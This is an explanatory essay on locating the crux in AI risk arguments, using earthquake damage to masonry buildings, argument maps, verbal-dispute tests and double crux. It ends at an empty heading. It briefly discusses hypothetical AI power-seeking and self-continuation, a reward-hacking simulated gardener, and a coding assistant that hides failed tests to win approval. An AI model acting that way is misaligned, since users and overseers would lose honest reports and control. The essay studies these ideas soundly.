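# How to find the crux when an AI risk argument joins a general claim to a classification

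## The form of the argument and where it can be disputed

Many arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on two premises. The first, the general claim, is that systems of a certain kind fail, or tend to fail, for a certain reason. The second, the classification, is that a particular way of building AI produces a system of that kind. It follows that this way of building AI will fail, or will tend to. Failure here may mean anything from a product that misbehaves to a system its makers can no longer control.

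Some people who reject such conclusions doubt the general claim, some doubt the classification, and some take the system's name to mean a different kind of system. All of them will say the argument is wrong, so two people can spend a long time trading evidence about a premise they already agree on. Argument maps, tests for shifts of meaning, and a form of conversation called double crux are ways to find the premise they disagree on.

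Buildings show the structure more plainly than AI does, because engineers have watched a great many of them fail. Take a town that is worried about its old brick town hall:

- General claim: unreinforced masonry buildings collapse in strong earthquakes, because their walls cannot bear tension.
- Classification: the town hall is an unreinforced masonry building.
- Conclusion: the town hall will collapse in a strong earthquake.

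Masonry is brick, block or stone, usually held together with mortar. It is unreinforced when no steel bars run through it. Tension is the force that pulls a material apart. The argument has this form: systems of kind K fail for reason P, A is a system of kind K, and so A fails.

### Validity and the middle term

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument is sound when its premises are also true. Anyone who accepts that an argument is valid but rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

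The validity of the town hall argument depends on the phrase "unreinforced masonry building", which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Logicians call such a phrase the middle term. It connects the premises only if it means the same thing in both. If its meaning differs, the conclusion does not follow.

The general claim also has to run in the right direction. Even if most buildings that collapse in earthquakes are unreinforced masonry, it does not follow that most unreinforced masonry buildings collapse, which is the claim the argument requires.

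### All, most, and unless something is done

The general claim about masonry doesn't say whether it covers all unreinforced masonry buildings. If it means that all of them collapse in strong earthquakes, then the town hall will collapse in one, and no other fact about the hall can weaken that conclusion. But a single surviving building refutes the premise, and thousands have survived. *Unreinforced Masonry Buildings and Earthquakes* (Reitherman and Perry, 2009), a guide for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, compiles figures on 4,457 such buildings in the strongly shaken districts of six American earthquakes between 1886 and 1983. One-fifth of them collapsed partly or completely.

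So "most collapse" is also false, but "most drop potentially lethal amounts of brickwork" is true, since five in six did. Anyone who states a general claim therefore has to specify its strength and the meaning of "fail" together, because whether "most fail" is true depends on what "fail" means.

A "most" claim supports only a probable conclusion about a single case. If the town hall is a typical member of its kind, and the shaking is like the shaking in those six earthquakes, the chance that it will shed dangerous brickwork is about five in six. Other facts about the hall can change that number a lot. Paso Robles in California had 53 unreinforced masonry buildings when an earthquake struck nearby in 2003. None of the nine that owners had already strengthened suffered major damage, according to Reitherman and Perry, while many of the others were later demolished. Someone who learns that the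 hall has been strengthened should therefore use the figure for strengthened buildings instead of the figure for the whole kind.

If the general claim is that unreinforced masonry buildings fail unless someone does something about them, then adding the classification shows only that the town hall will fail unless someone does something about it. To conclude that it will fail, the argument needs a third premise, that nobody has done the work and nobody will do it in time.

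A critic who answers an "unless" claim by pointing out that people are doing something has also to say whether they are doing enough. *The Performance of Earthquake Strengthened URM Buildings in the Christchurch CBD* (Ingham and Griffith, 2011), written for a royal commission, covers 370 unreinforced masonry buildings in the city centre after the February 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Of the buildings with no earlier strengthening, 97% suffered serious damage or collapsed. The share was 60% for buildings strengthened to less than a third of the standard for new construction, 72% for those between one and two thirds, 24% for those between two thirds and the full standard, and zero for those at or above it. Engineers could assign a strengthening level to only 94 buildings, so the rise from 60% to 72% may be due to chance. Still, most buildings escaped serious damage only where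 strengthening had reached at least two thirds of the standard.

### Five places to disagree

Someone who does not expect the town hall to collapse may deny the general claim. The American figures support this denial well if the claim is about collapse, but poorly if it is about falling bricks.

A critic may instead dispute the reason behind the general claim. Reitherman and Perry describe unreinforced walls as strong under compression but weak when shaking makes them bend or makes one part slide past another. Bending stretches one face of a wall, so "cannot bear tension" is fair shorthand for part of the problem. They also give five other reasons: the walls are heavy, which raises the forces on them; the floors and roof are too flexible to brace them; the connections between walls and floors are weak or missing; masonry parapets and ornaments are common; and no engineer designed the building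 with earthquakes in mind. If a critic refuted the point about tension, the other five reasons would remain, and the general claim might well still hold. Even if every explanation were refuted, a century of damage records could still support the claim about brick buildings. No such records exist for AI systems more capable than any that people have built. The general claim about those systems depends almost entirely on the reason given for it, so a good objection to that reason weakens the claim far more.

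The classification can be wrong even when it looks obvious. Builders sometimes cover a reinforced concrete wall with a thin layer of brick, so that it looks like a brick wall from the street. Reitherman and Perry's simple test is to look for rows of bricks laid end-on, which usually mean that the wall is solid masonry with no room inside for steel. Disputes about classification go better when both sides accept a test like this.

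A critic can also accept the general claim as a rule, accept the classification, and say that the town hall is an exception because it has steel ties. Such an exception contradicts an "all" claim but is consistent with a "most" or an "unless" claim. The critic also needs evidence that the ties are adequate. Builders tie walls to floors and roofs with long bolts, whose washers show on the outside as a row of saucer-sized discs. But many old buildings have similar-looking washers from anchors that predate earthquake codes, and engineers generally find those anchors inadequate. In Christchurch, 44% of the parapets that owners had braced still failed, compared with 84% of the unbraced ones. Ingham and Griffith attribute the failures of braced parapets partly to the poor performance of bolts glued into the brickwork.

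Finally, the middle term may change its meaning between the premises. To an engineer, a hall with steel ties is still unreinforced masonry, because no bars run through its walls. A town councillor might call the same hall reinforced because it contains steel. Suppose an engineer classes the hall as unreinforced masonry, and the council therefore applies the Christchurch figure of 97% to it, although that figure covers only buildings without any strengthening. Each premise is true in its own sense of the term, but the conclusion does not follow. The steel ties can therefore enter the debate as an exception, as a denial of the classification or as a confusion about words, depending on what the speakers mean by "unreinforced".

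People can raise objections that their own view doesn't depend on. A belief is a crux if changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, uses the word in roughly this way. If someone expects the town hall to collapse only because it is unreinforced masonry, then classifying the hall as unreinforced masonry is a crux for them. It would not be a crux if they would expect the collapse anyway because the hall stands on a failing slope.

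### Why a failed argument does not show safety

Suppose the critic is right, and an inspection finds steel bars through every wall of the hall. The argument is then unsound and no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, because a building can fail for reasons unrelated to unreinforced masonry. In the September 2010 Christchurch earthquake, most of the shaking damage was confined to unreinforced masonry. In the February 2011 earthquake, according to *Performance of unreinforced clay brick masonry buildings*, buildings of every type suffered damage, in shaking that in some places exceeded twice the level engineers had designed for. A well-built hall can also be damaged if the parapet of a neighbouring brick building falls through its roof.

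The inspection would still be very good news. Reitherman and Perry estimate that a strong earthquake severely damages fewer than 5% of code-compliant modern buildings of most kinds, compared with more than half of unreinforced masonry buildings. But the reassurance comes from the record of modern buildings rather than from the failure of the old argument, so it depends on a new argument with its own general claim and classification.

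The same holds for AI. Someone who shows that a particular system has no goals has answered the arguments about systems that pursue goals, but criminals may still use that system, and it may still produce faulty code or give misleading advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists the last two among the failures of current systems.

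### The AI terms

In most disputes about AI risk, an agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on the world. More precise definitions differ in ways that matter. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines an artificial agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals, has beliefs about the world, and behaves in the way it believes will best achieve its goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater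 would cool the room.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, which makes that behaviour more likely. The reward function is the rule that assigns the rewards, and it may not capture what the designers wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated gardener whose reward function penalised it for any dry tomatoes it could see. The gardener learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

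Reinforcement learning also gives an example of a middle term that shifts. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the training process is an agent because it would have produced different behaviour in a different world, but the trained system generally is not, because its way of acting no longer changes. An argument that takes a general claim about the training process and applies it to the trained system makes the same mistake as the council with its 97%.

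A language model is a system that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text. Training adjusts the strengths of millions or billions of connections inside the model, and developers do not write its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of such models as still poorly understood. This makes a model harder to classify than a wall, which one can inspect for bricks laid end-on. Much of the training is imitative learning, which means training a system to produce what a human would have produced in the same situation. Developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards, so a single model can belong to both kinds. They can also build a language model into a larger system that acts. In the arrangement Tarsney describes, a user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and software carries it out and feeds back the results. Tarsney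 considers these larger systems agentic, but does not consider language models particularly agentic by themselves.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same subgoals. Whether an agent wants to cure a disease or make paperclips, it will do better if it stays switched on and has resources. Thorstad distinguishes three versions of this general claim. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger version is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money, which is useful for nearly everything and which most people want, though few would rob a bank for it even if they could get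 away with it. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish the strongest version. If that is right, those arguments fail, but agents may still seek power.

Tarsney defends a more modest claim, that agents have some tendency to seek power by default, meaning unless something is done to prevent it. To get from there to catastrophe, Tarsney needs two further premises. Developers must find it hard to be confident, before they release an agent, that training has removed the tendency, and an agent with superhuman abilities that values power as a means must be a catastrophic danger. Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, so that a subgoal is convergent if most possible goals favour it. The damage figures for masonry count actual buildings, whereas "most" here refers to possible goals. How relevant these are to the agents developers will build depends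 on how well developers can choose the goals.

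## Mapping the argument and checking that its key term keeps one meaning

An argument map is a diagram of a conclusion, the premises that jointly support it, and the reasons for and against each premise. It helps in a dispute because critics have to decide which premise each objection is against. People draw maps on paper or with software, such as the program the philosopher Tim van Gelder developed for teaching. Researchers have tested whether students who practise mapping reason better.

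### Drawing the map

The conclusion goes at the top, as a full sentence that could turn out to be false. "The town hall is dangerous" is too vague, because two people could both accept it while expecting different things. A better conclusion is that the town hall would suffer serious damage or collapse in shaking like that of February 2011, because the Christchurch figures count buildings that suffered serious damage or collapsed.

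The general claim and the classification go side by side under the conclusion, joined by a bracket, because neither supports it without the other. Someone who doesn't know how unreinforced masonry buildings behave has no reason to worry on learning that the hall is one. A reason that would support the conclusion on its own, such as a failing slope under the hall, gets a separate branch.

The next step is to find the premises that nobody has stated. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Walton (2008), in *Arguing from Definition to Verbal Classification*, gives the example "your thesis is heresy, therefore your thesis is wrong" from a theological quarrel. The missing premise is that all heresy is wrong. Once someone writes it down, the accused can ask why anyone should believe it, given that "heresy" may mean only disagreement with the church.

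Van Gelder teaches a nearly mechanical way to find missing premises. Every important term in a premise should also appear in the conclusion or another premise. Suppose the general claim is about masonry buildings "with no earlier strengthening", and the classification is only that the hall is unreinforced masonry. Strengthening is then mentioned only once, so the argument needs another premise, that nobody has strengthened the hall. Missing premises such as "the hall is typical of its kind" and "nobody will do the work in time" are easier to overlook because leaving them out leaves no term unmatched.

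Each reason or objection then goes under the statement it bears on. For the town hall, part of the map might look like this:

- Conclusion: in shaking like that of February 2011, the town hall would suffer serious damage or collapse.
  - General claim: most unreinforced masonry buildings would.
    - For: 97% of the unstrengthened ones in central Christchurch did.
    - For: their walls cannot bear tension.
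    - Against: none of those strengthened to the full standard did.
  - Classification: the town hall is an unreinforced masonry building.
    - For: its walls have rows of bricks laid end-on.
    - Against: it contains steel.
  - Unstated: the town hall is typical of its kind.
    - Against: steel bolts tie its walls to its floors.
      - Against that: engineers generally find old anchors of this sort inadequate.
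  - Unstated: nobody will strengthen it before the earthquake.
    - Against: the council has voted money for the work.
      - Against that: the money would bring it to only a third of the standard for new buildings.

Some objections are weaker than they sound. The record of the fully strengthened buildings would refute a claim about "all", but the general claim here is about "most". Other objections don't belong on the map because they don't challenge any premise. Engineers earn money from strengthening work, for example, but that doesn't count against a premise unless the premise rests on those engineers' word.

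However, the steel appears in two places on the map because nobody has settled what "unreinforced" means. The duplication is easy to see there, but we can remove it only by defining the word.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin laid arguments out differently. In his layout, a fact leads to a claim through a warrant, a general statement that permits the step, and exceptions are listed separately. Walton describes how Arthur Hastings, who studied forms of argument, used this layout on a case against buying health insurance. The fact is that policyholders get back only 40% of the premiums as benefits. The warrant is that a 40% return can be called poor, and the exception is "unless other companies can do better". In the town hall argument, the classification is the fact, the general claim is the warrant, and the exception is "unless someone has strengthened it enough". The layout suits "most" and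 "unless" claims because anyone who fills it in has to consider exceptions from the start. In a map of premises, the same exception appears as an objection to an extra premise.

### Questions to ask about each premise

Walton calls this kind of reasoning argument from verbal classification. A thing *a* has property F; anything with F can be classified as having property G; so *a* has G. Here *a* is the town hall, F is being unreinforced masonry, and G is being liable to serious damage. The labels can be confusing, because Walton's "classification premise" is the general claim, and the classification is Walton's "individual premise".

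The scheme comes with two critical questions: whether the hall definitely has F or there is room for doubt, and whether the general claim is strong or weak. Someone could answer both favourably and still make the council's mistake with the 97%, because neither question is about whether F means the same thing in both premises. The first question on Hastings's older list of seven is what definition the speaker is relying on. Asking it separately for each premise reveals the mistake. Hastings also asked whether the thing would fit better into another category. The tied hall might, since Christchurch has separate figures for partly strengthened buildings.

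Lumer objects in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes* that many of Walton's schemes are fallacious if the purpose of arguing is to reach true beliefs. That is a good reason to treat the critical questions only as a checklist, because an argument can pass them all and still be open to objections nobody thought to raise.

Even a well-supported classification may rest on a definition or on a sign, and people often confuse the two. *When Meaning Becomes Controversial* (Pruś and Macagno, 2024) gives the example of an argument that a restaurant must be luxurious because it charges £30 for a fry-up. The price may be evidence of luxury, or the speaker may mean "expensive" by "luxurious". For the engineer, a building is unreinforced by definition if its walls have no bars, while bricks laid end-on are only a sign of this. Drilling into the wall can show that the sign was misleading, but it can't show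 whether a hall with ties but no bars should count as reinforced.

### Testing whether the term has shifted

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what an expression means and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between some people and a factual one between others. Two engineers arguing over whether a hall is unreinforced may disagree about what is inside its walls. An engineer and a councillor having the same argument may agree on how the walls are built and differ only over what "unreinforced" means.

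Chalmers's test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word on which the two people still disagree, and whose settlement would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If there is none, it was probably verbal.

One way to check whether a dispute is only about a word is to ban the word and see whether the two sides still disagree. Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can stop using the word and still disagree about whether he used the knife. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Walton reports that more than 300 scientists signed a petition against the definition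 within five days. But when Chalmers bans the word "planet", it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that the two sides still dispute.

Suppose the engineer and the councillor try this with "unreinforced". They agree that no bars run through the walls and that bolts tie the walls to the floors. If they also agree about what an earthquake would do, their argument was about a word. But the councillor may expect the ties to hold while the engineer doesn't, and whether they would hold is a better question to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute partly verbal when it is partly about a word and partly about substance, and he thinks many philosophical disputes are like this.

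A variant, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, replaces the contested word with a numbered term for each meaning. It is especially good at catching a middle term whose meaning shifts. For example, unreinforced₁ could mean that no bars run through the walls, and unreinforced₂ that, in addition, nobody has strengthened the building in any way. The reader can then check both premises in each sense.

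| Sense | General claim | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Unreinforced₁ | Weaker than 97%, because the kind includes strengthened buildings, some of which came through well | True |
| Unreinforced₂ | Strong: 97% in Christchurch | False, if the ties count as strengthening |

The argument works only if both premises are good enough in the same row. The council had taken the general claim from the second row and the classification from the first.

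Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) recommends much the same exercise, named after a party game in which players describe a thing without using the obvious words for it. Suppose one person says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and another says that it doesn't. If neither can use the word "sound", the first says that the tree makes the air vibrate, the second says that nobody has the experience of hearing it, and they no longer disagree. Yudkowsky also bans short synonyms, and asks people to describe what they would observe and what is going on inside the thing. The ban on synonyms matters in arguments about AI because someone who gives up the word "agent" is likely to use "wants", "tries" or "goal" instead, and any of these may hide the same difference in meaning.

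The exercise also uncovers disagreements hidden by a shared word. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years. If they had to describe what they expect to see without saying "computers" or "think", their answers might conflict badly. Two people can likewise accept every line of an argument map and still expect incompatible things, so the test is worth running on the premises that everyone accepts.

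Giving up the key term can go wrong when a language has no other words for the subject. Chalmers notes that if a language's only moral term were "good", speakers who gave up the word might be unable to state a real moral disagreement. He expects such cases to be rare in English and to involve only very basic concepts. Still, if an opponent doesn't immediately put a thought in other words, that is only weak evidence that there was no thought.

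### When a true label misleads

A term can keep one meaning throughout an argument and still mislead people. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "noncentral fallacy" for judging an unusual member of a category by the typical member. For example, Martin Luther King was strictly speaking a criminal, because he broke the law in protesting against segregation. But people dislike criminals because typical ones rob and hurt others, and King did neither. Someone who objects to a statue of him because he was a criminal is classifying him correctly but applying a judgment that depends on features he lacked.

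The corresponding mistake about the hall would be to establish that it is unreinforced masonry and then refuse to consider its ties. Only the refusal is fallacious, because what usually happens to unreinforced masonry is good evidence about the hall until someone mentions the ties.

Critics can overuse the idea, because every category has less typical members and almost any general claim will cover some of them. *Defending the Non Central Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reasonably asks critics to show how the argument loses its force once one sees the pattern. A critic who calls the hall an atypical masonry building therefore has to name the difference and connect it to the reason for the general claim. For example, an unusual coat of paint does nothing for a wall that cannot bear tension, but a well-anchored tie might keep the wall attached to the floor.

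### Narrow and broad kinds

The table of the two senses of "unreinforced" also shows a trade-off. If the kind includes only masonry that nobody has strengthened, the general claim is strong but the classification is in doubt. Broadening the kind to any masonry without bars makes the classification safe but weakens the general claim.

This trade-off does not always hold. Narrowing the kind can never make the classification more probable, because anything in the narrow kind is also in the broad one. It strengthens the general claim only if it leaves out members that would have been safe. Yudkowsky's *Disguised Queries* describes a factory whose workers sort blue, egg-shaped "bleggs" from red cubes. About 98% of bleggs contain the metal vanadium, but only 92% of hard bleggs do. Narrowing an argument about vanadium from bleggs to hard bleggs would weaken both premises.

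The word "agent" can be stretched in the same way. If it covers everything that chooses actions for their expected effect, it may cover a chess program, and the claim that agents tend to seek power looks doubtful. If it covers only systems that pursue open-ended goals for years and plan around interference, the claim is far more plausible, but someone has to show that a particular way of building AI produces such a system. "Maximises expected utility" roughly means "does whatever promises the best average result by its own scoring", and it can also have a loose sense that fits many systems and a strict one that fits few.

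Someone defending an argument can easily make the mistake of thinking of the narrow kind when supporting the general claim and the broad kind when supporting the classification. Critics make the reverse mistake. They refute the general claim by pointing to chess programs, then refute the classification by pointing out that today's systems don't scheme for years. Each objection may be right about the kind it addresses, but the defender may have meant something in between, in which case neither objection refutes the defender's argument.

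### Redrawing the kind

Critics who believe the same things can still object at different places on the map. Three critics might all believe that the hall has ties and no bars, that untied masonry fails, and that tied masonry does not. The first says "the hall is an exception, because it has ties", and so accepts the classification. The second says "the hall is not the kind of building that fails", and so rejects the classification, but only after redefining the kind, without saying so, as masonry without ties. The third keeps the original kind and denies the general claim, because masonry with ties survives.

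For example, suppose a surveyor is certain that the walls contain no bars and thinks there is a 40% chance that the ties are useless. The surveyor puts the chance of serious damage at 97% if the ties are useless and 50% if they work.

If the kind is masonry without working ties, the surveyor gives the general claim 97% and the classification 40%, which together contribute about 39%. The chance that the ties work and the hall fails anyway adds another 30% (60% × 50%), for a total of about 69%. If the kind is any masonry without bars, the surveyor gives the classification 100% and the general claim 69% for a hall like this one. The doubt has moved from the classification to the general claim, but the surveyor's opinion about the hall hasn't changed.

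So "which premise do you reject?" may have no definite answer until people have defined the kind. In the extreme case, someone defines it as "buildings that would fail". The general claim is then true but empty, and the whole argument depends on the classification. *Taboo Your Words* makes a similar point about the old syllogism about Socrates. If being mortal is part of the definition of "human", "all humans are mortal" gives no new information, and one cannot know that Socrates is human without already knowing that he is mortal.

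Redefining the term doesn't change what people expect to happen to the hall. If one person gives it a 69% chance of serious damage and another gives it 10%, they will still disagree whatever words they use. But people who agree on that number can have different reasons for it. One critic may expect the hall to stand because the walls contain hidden bars, another because the ties are good. Drilling into a wall and finding no bars would change the first critic's mind but not the second's.

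Expectations about other cases also survive, and they reveal more about the critic's reasons. A critic who trusts the ties should be able to say what would happen to the same hall without them, what would happen to the hall in the next town, which has the same ties, and why 44% of the braced parapets in Christchurch failed. If the critic is confident about this hall but not about the next town's, the ties cannot be the whole reason, and the critic needs to say what other difference matters. Nobody can observe an unbuilt AI system the way they can observe a hall in an earthquake, so the useful questions are about systems people can test now and about which design changes would make the critic start to worry.

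Locating the disagreement on a map can still help. Once the kind of building is defined, people can use the location to decide whether to study the record of other buildings or inspect the hall. They should define the kind before arguing, using a test that both sides accept and that doesn't mention failure. It's usually most convenient to choose a kind for which somebody has kept records.

### Disputes about how to use a word

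Some people who agree about the bars, the ties and the likely damage will still argue about the word "unreinforced", and they may have a good reason. If a by-law obliges owners to strengthen every unreinforced masonry building, the owner of a hall with ties has to pay for that work only if the hall counts as unreinforced.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker argues for a way of using a word by using it that way. In one of their examples, two cooks agree about how a chili tastes, but one calls it spicy and the other says it isn't. If they agree to call it spicy, they won't add more chili powder, so they are settling what to do next. They disagree even though both may be speaking truly, each by a different standard of spiciness.

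A real disagreement therefore doesn't prove that two people mean the same thing by a word. Two researchers may argue sincerely about whether a system is an "agent" while using different definitions of the word, particularly if a law or a company's safety policy attaches duties to it.

Philosophers disagree about how much this explains. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that people can have a genuine dispute about values without negotiating over a word, and that negotiating over a word doesn't guarantee such a dispute. The negotiation view is also close to that of Chalmers, who accepts that words matter in law and wherever a label such as "torture" affects how people treat an act. He calls a dispute *merely* verbal only when it has no such effects. The distinction matters in practice because, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*,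 the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over.

The town can fix this with a second map, which concludes that the by-law should cover halls with ties, based on cost, fairness, the danger to people on the pavement and how easily an inspector could apply the rule. One of the reasons in this map comes from the first map. It is the chance that such a hall would fail, which stays the same however the council words the by-law.

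## Using double crux and probabilities to find the premise that matters

An argument map shows every place where two people could disagree. On a contested subject they will disagree in several of those places, and the map doesn't show which disagreement keeps them from agreeing on the conclusion. Double crux is a way to identify that disagreement through conversation. A simple probability calculation can also identify it, and can show why there is sometimes no such crux.

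### The method CFAR taught

CFAR developed double crux for its workshops and in 2016 published a full account by Duncan Sabien, one of its instructors. Part of the idea appeared earlier, in 2008, when Yudkowsky asked people who raise an objection to check whether it is their "true rejection", since many critics would go on rejecting a view even if someone fully answered their objection. In double crux, both sides of a dispute ask themselves this question. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on cruxes lists "true rejection" as a related concept.

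In double crux, two people who disagree about a statement, A, look for a second statement, B, about which they also disagree. The person who accepts A must be willing to give it up if B turns out to be false, and the person who rejects A must be willing to accept it if B turns out to be true. Ideally, B is also easier to check than A. In the example in LessWrong's *Double Crux*, A is that a lake is safe to swim in, and B is that there are no crocodiles in it.

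Finding B counts as success even if nobody has looked in the lake yet. In Sabien's *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, the goal is for both people to accept the same if-then statements, in this case that the lake is safe if it has no crocodiles and unsafe if it does.

CFAR lists four conditions for double crux. Each person must be able to accept that they might be the one who is wrong, assume good faith, meaning that the other person's experiences could have led anyone to the same view, and be curious. They must also think that a well-defined question has a right answer even if nobody will ever find it, as with the number of grasshoppers alive at this moment. The last condition excludes some disputes, such as whether a by-law ought to call a hall with steel ties "unreinforced". That question has no right answer, at least until the councillors agree on what the by-law is for.

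Sabien defends assuming good faith by comparing people to marbles in a bag, 70% of them black. Someone who always guesses "black" will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses "white" for a random 30% of the draws will be right only 58% of the time. But the comparison holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and trusting a liar in a negotiation can do far more harm than suspecting an honest colleague. Sabien accepts that double crux doesn't suit some conversations.

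The method has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be one of degree, as when one person is 60% sure of something and the other 90%.
2. Make it specific, by defining the terms and choosing a test case. Whether someone should have greeted Steve in the office yesterday is easier to discuss than whether they should be more outgoing.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person first writes down what would change their own mind, and then they compare lists.
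4. Test the candidate. Each person imagines that B has turned out the other way and checks whether their view of A really changes.
5. Repeat, with B in place of A, until there is something to look up or an experiment to run.

CFAR distinguishes a strong version of double crux, in which both people know the method and have agreed to use it, from a weak version, in which only one does. The weak version is harder because an angry opponent may see a request for underlying reasons as a trap. CFAR advises the person who knows the method to go first by giving their own reasons, saying what would refute those reasons, and asking what the other person has seen that they haven't.

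In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Eli Tyre, who has taught the method more than anyone else at CFAR, gives a facilitator four steps for finding a double crux. The facilitator restates the first person's point until that person agrees with the wording, then asks whether it is a crux for them. The facilitator then asks the second person whether they believe the point, and whether changing their mind about it would change their mind about the original dispute. Each step can take 15 minutes.

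### A two-premise argument in conversation

Suppose a company plans to train a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever users approve of its work. Ana expects the assistant to hide its mistakes and Ben doesn't. Ana's argument has two premises:

- General claim: assistants that seek approval hide their mistakes.
- Classification: this training will produce an assistant that seeks approval.

They first define their terms. An assistant hides its mistakes if it regularly hands over code that failed a test without mentioning the failure. It seeks approval if its judgments depend on what the user would like to hear. For example, it praises a design when the user claims to have made it, but criticises the same design when the user says a rival did. The second definition doesn't involve failed tests, so someone can accept the classification without already accepting the conclusion.

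Their colleague Mei facilitates and asks Ana for a reason. "An assistant that seeks approval won't report a failed test," Ana says, "because nobody gives a thumbs-up to broken code." Mei asks whether Ana would stop worrying if such assistants turned out to report their failures. "Mostly, yes," Ana says, so the general claim is a crux for her. But when Mei asks Ben about the claim, he says he agrees with Ana and wouldn't trust such an assistant either.

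That rules out the general claim as a double crux, because Ana and Ben don't disagree about it. Mei goes back to Ana, who says the company is rewarding the assistant for approval, so it will seek approval. If it didn't, she would expect few hidden failures. "I don't think it will seek approval," Ben says. "Users mostly approve of code that works, so I expect it to learn to write code that works." Mei asks him to suppose that it did seek approval, and that it praised every design he claimed as his own. "Then I'd expect it to hide failed tests as well," he says, "and I'd agree with Ana."

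The classification is therefore a double crux. Ana and Ben can stop discussing what approval-seeking assistants do and ask the company to train a small version of the assistant, then show it the same designs under different names.

Mei got one inconvenient answer when Ben agreed with the general claim, but she could have gotten others. If Ana had said that a point wouldn't change her mind, it would have been a supporting argument that they could debate for an hour with no effect, and Mei would have asked for another point. If Ben had said that the classification wouldn't change his mind, it would have been a crux only for Ana.

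A statement can pass all four moves and still not help, because it nearly repeats the original question. One reader tried Tyre's method on whether advertising is bad overall and found a double crux in how bad its bad effects are. For Ana and Ben, "users will be misled about failed tests" would be the same kind of double crux. The two premises are better places to look because each is about something other than the conclusion.

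### Measuring how much each premise matters

Ben agreed with the general claim, but he might be a little less sure of it than Ana. To see whether that matters, each of them can give three numbers:

- *g* is the chance that the assistant fails, here by hiding its mistakes, if it is a K system, here one that seeks approval.
- *c* is the chance that the training produces a K system.
- *b* is the chance that the assistant fails even though it is not a K system. It might have learned to hide mistakes by imitating programmers who did.

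The assistant can fail in either of two ways, and adding their chances gives the total:

chance of failure = *cg* + (1 − *c*)*b*

This is the law of total probability. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to relate a forecast to the forecasts someone would make after learning the answer to a sub-question. The surveyor's 69% for the town hall also came from this formula.

Suppose Ana and Ben give the numbers in the first two rows below. Each of the other rows is a premise swap, in which Ana replaces one of her numbers with Ben's and keeps the rest.

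| | *g* | *c* | *b* | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Ana with Ben's classification | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Ana with Ben's general claim | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 |

Ana would move almost all the way to Ben's conclusion if she adopted his view of the classification, but hardly at all if she adopted his view of the general claim.

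The shares depend on the order of the swaps. If Ana changes the classification first, it accounts for 0.56 of the 0.57 gap and the general claim for the remaining 0.01. If she changes the general claim first, it accounts for 0.08 and the classification for 0.49. Neither order is more correct, so it is fair to average them, which gives the classification about 0.525 of the gap and the general claim 0.045. When both people have the same *b*, these averages can be calculated directly. The classification's share is the difference between their values of *c*, multiplied by the amount by which their average *g* exceeds *b* (0.7 × 0.75). The general claim's share is the difference between their values of *g*, multiplied by their average *c* (0.1 × 0.45).

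The shortcut shows that a wide disagreement about a premise may matter very little. If both of them thought the training would almost certainly not produce an approval-seeker, they could disagree completely about approval-seekers and still give nearly the same forecast. And if *g* were equal to *b*, so that approval-seekers were no better or worse than other assistants, the classification would make no difference.

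Ana puts the chance of failure at 90% if the assistant seeks approval, and Ben puts it at 80%. Both put it at 10% if the assistant doesn't. They now accept nearly the same if-then statements, which was the goal of the conversation.

People tend to forget *b*. Ana and Ben might both put it at 0.7, perhaps because the assistant would learn from programmers who routinely hide failures. Ana's total would then be 0.86, and adopting Ben's classification would lower it only to 0.72.

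The formula can expose reasons that someone hasn't stated. With *c* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.1, Ana's total cannot exceed 0.82, however sure she is of the general claim. If she says she is 95% certain the assistant will hide its mistakes, either one of her numbers is wrong or she has another reason for expecting failure, which belongs in *b*. People sometimes discover such reasons only after settling a supposed crux and finding that their view of the conclusion hasn't changed.

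### A crux for the believer but not for the doubter

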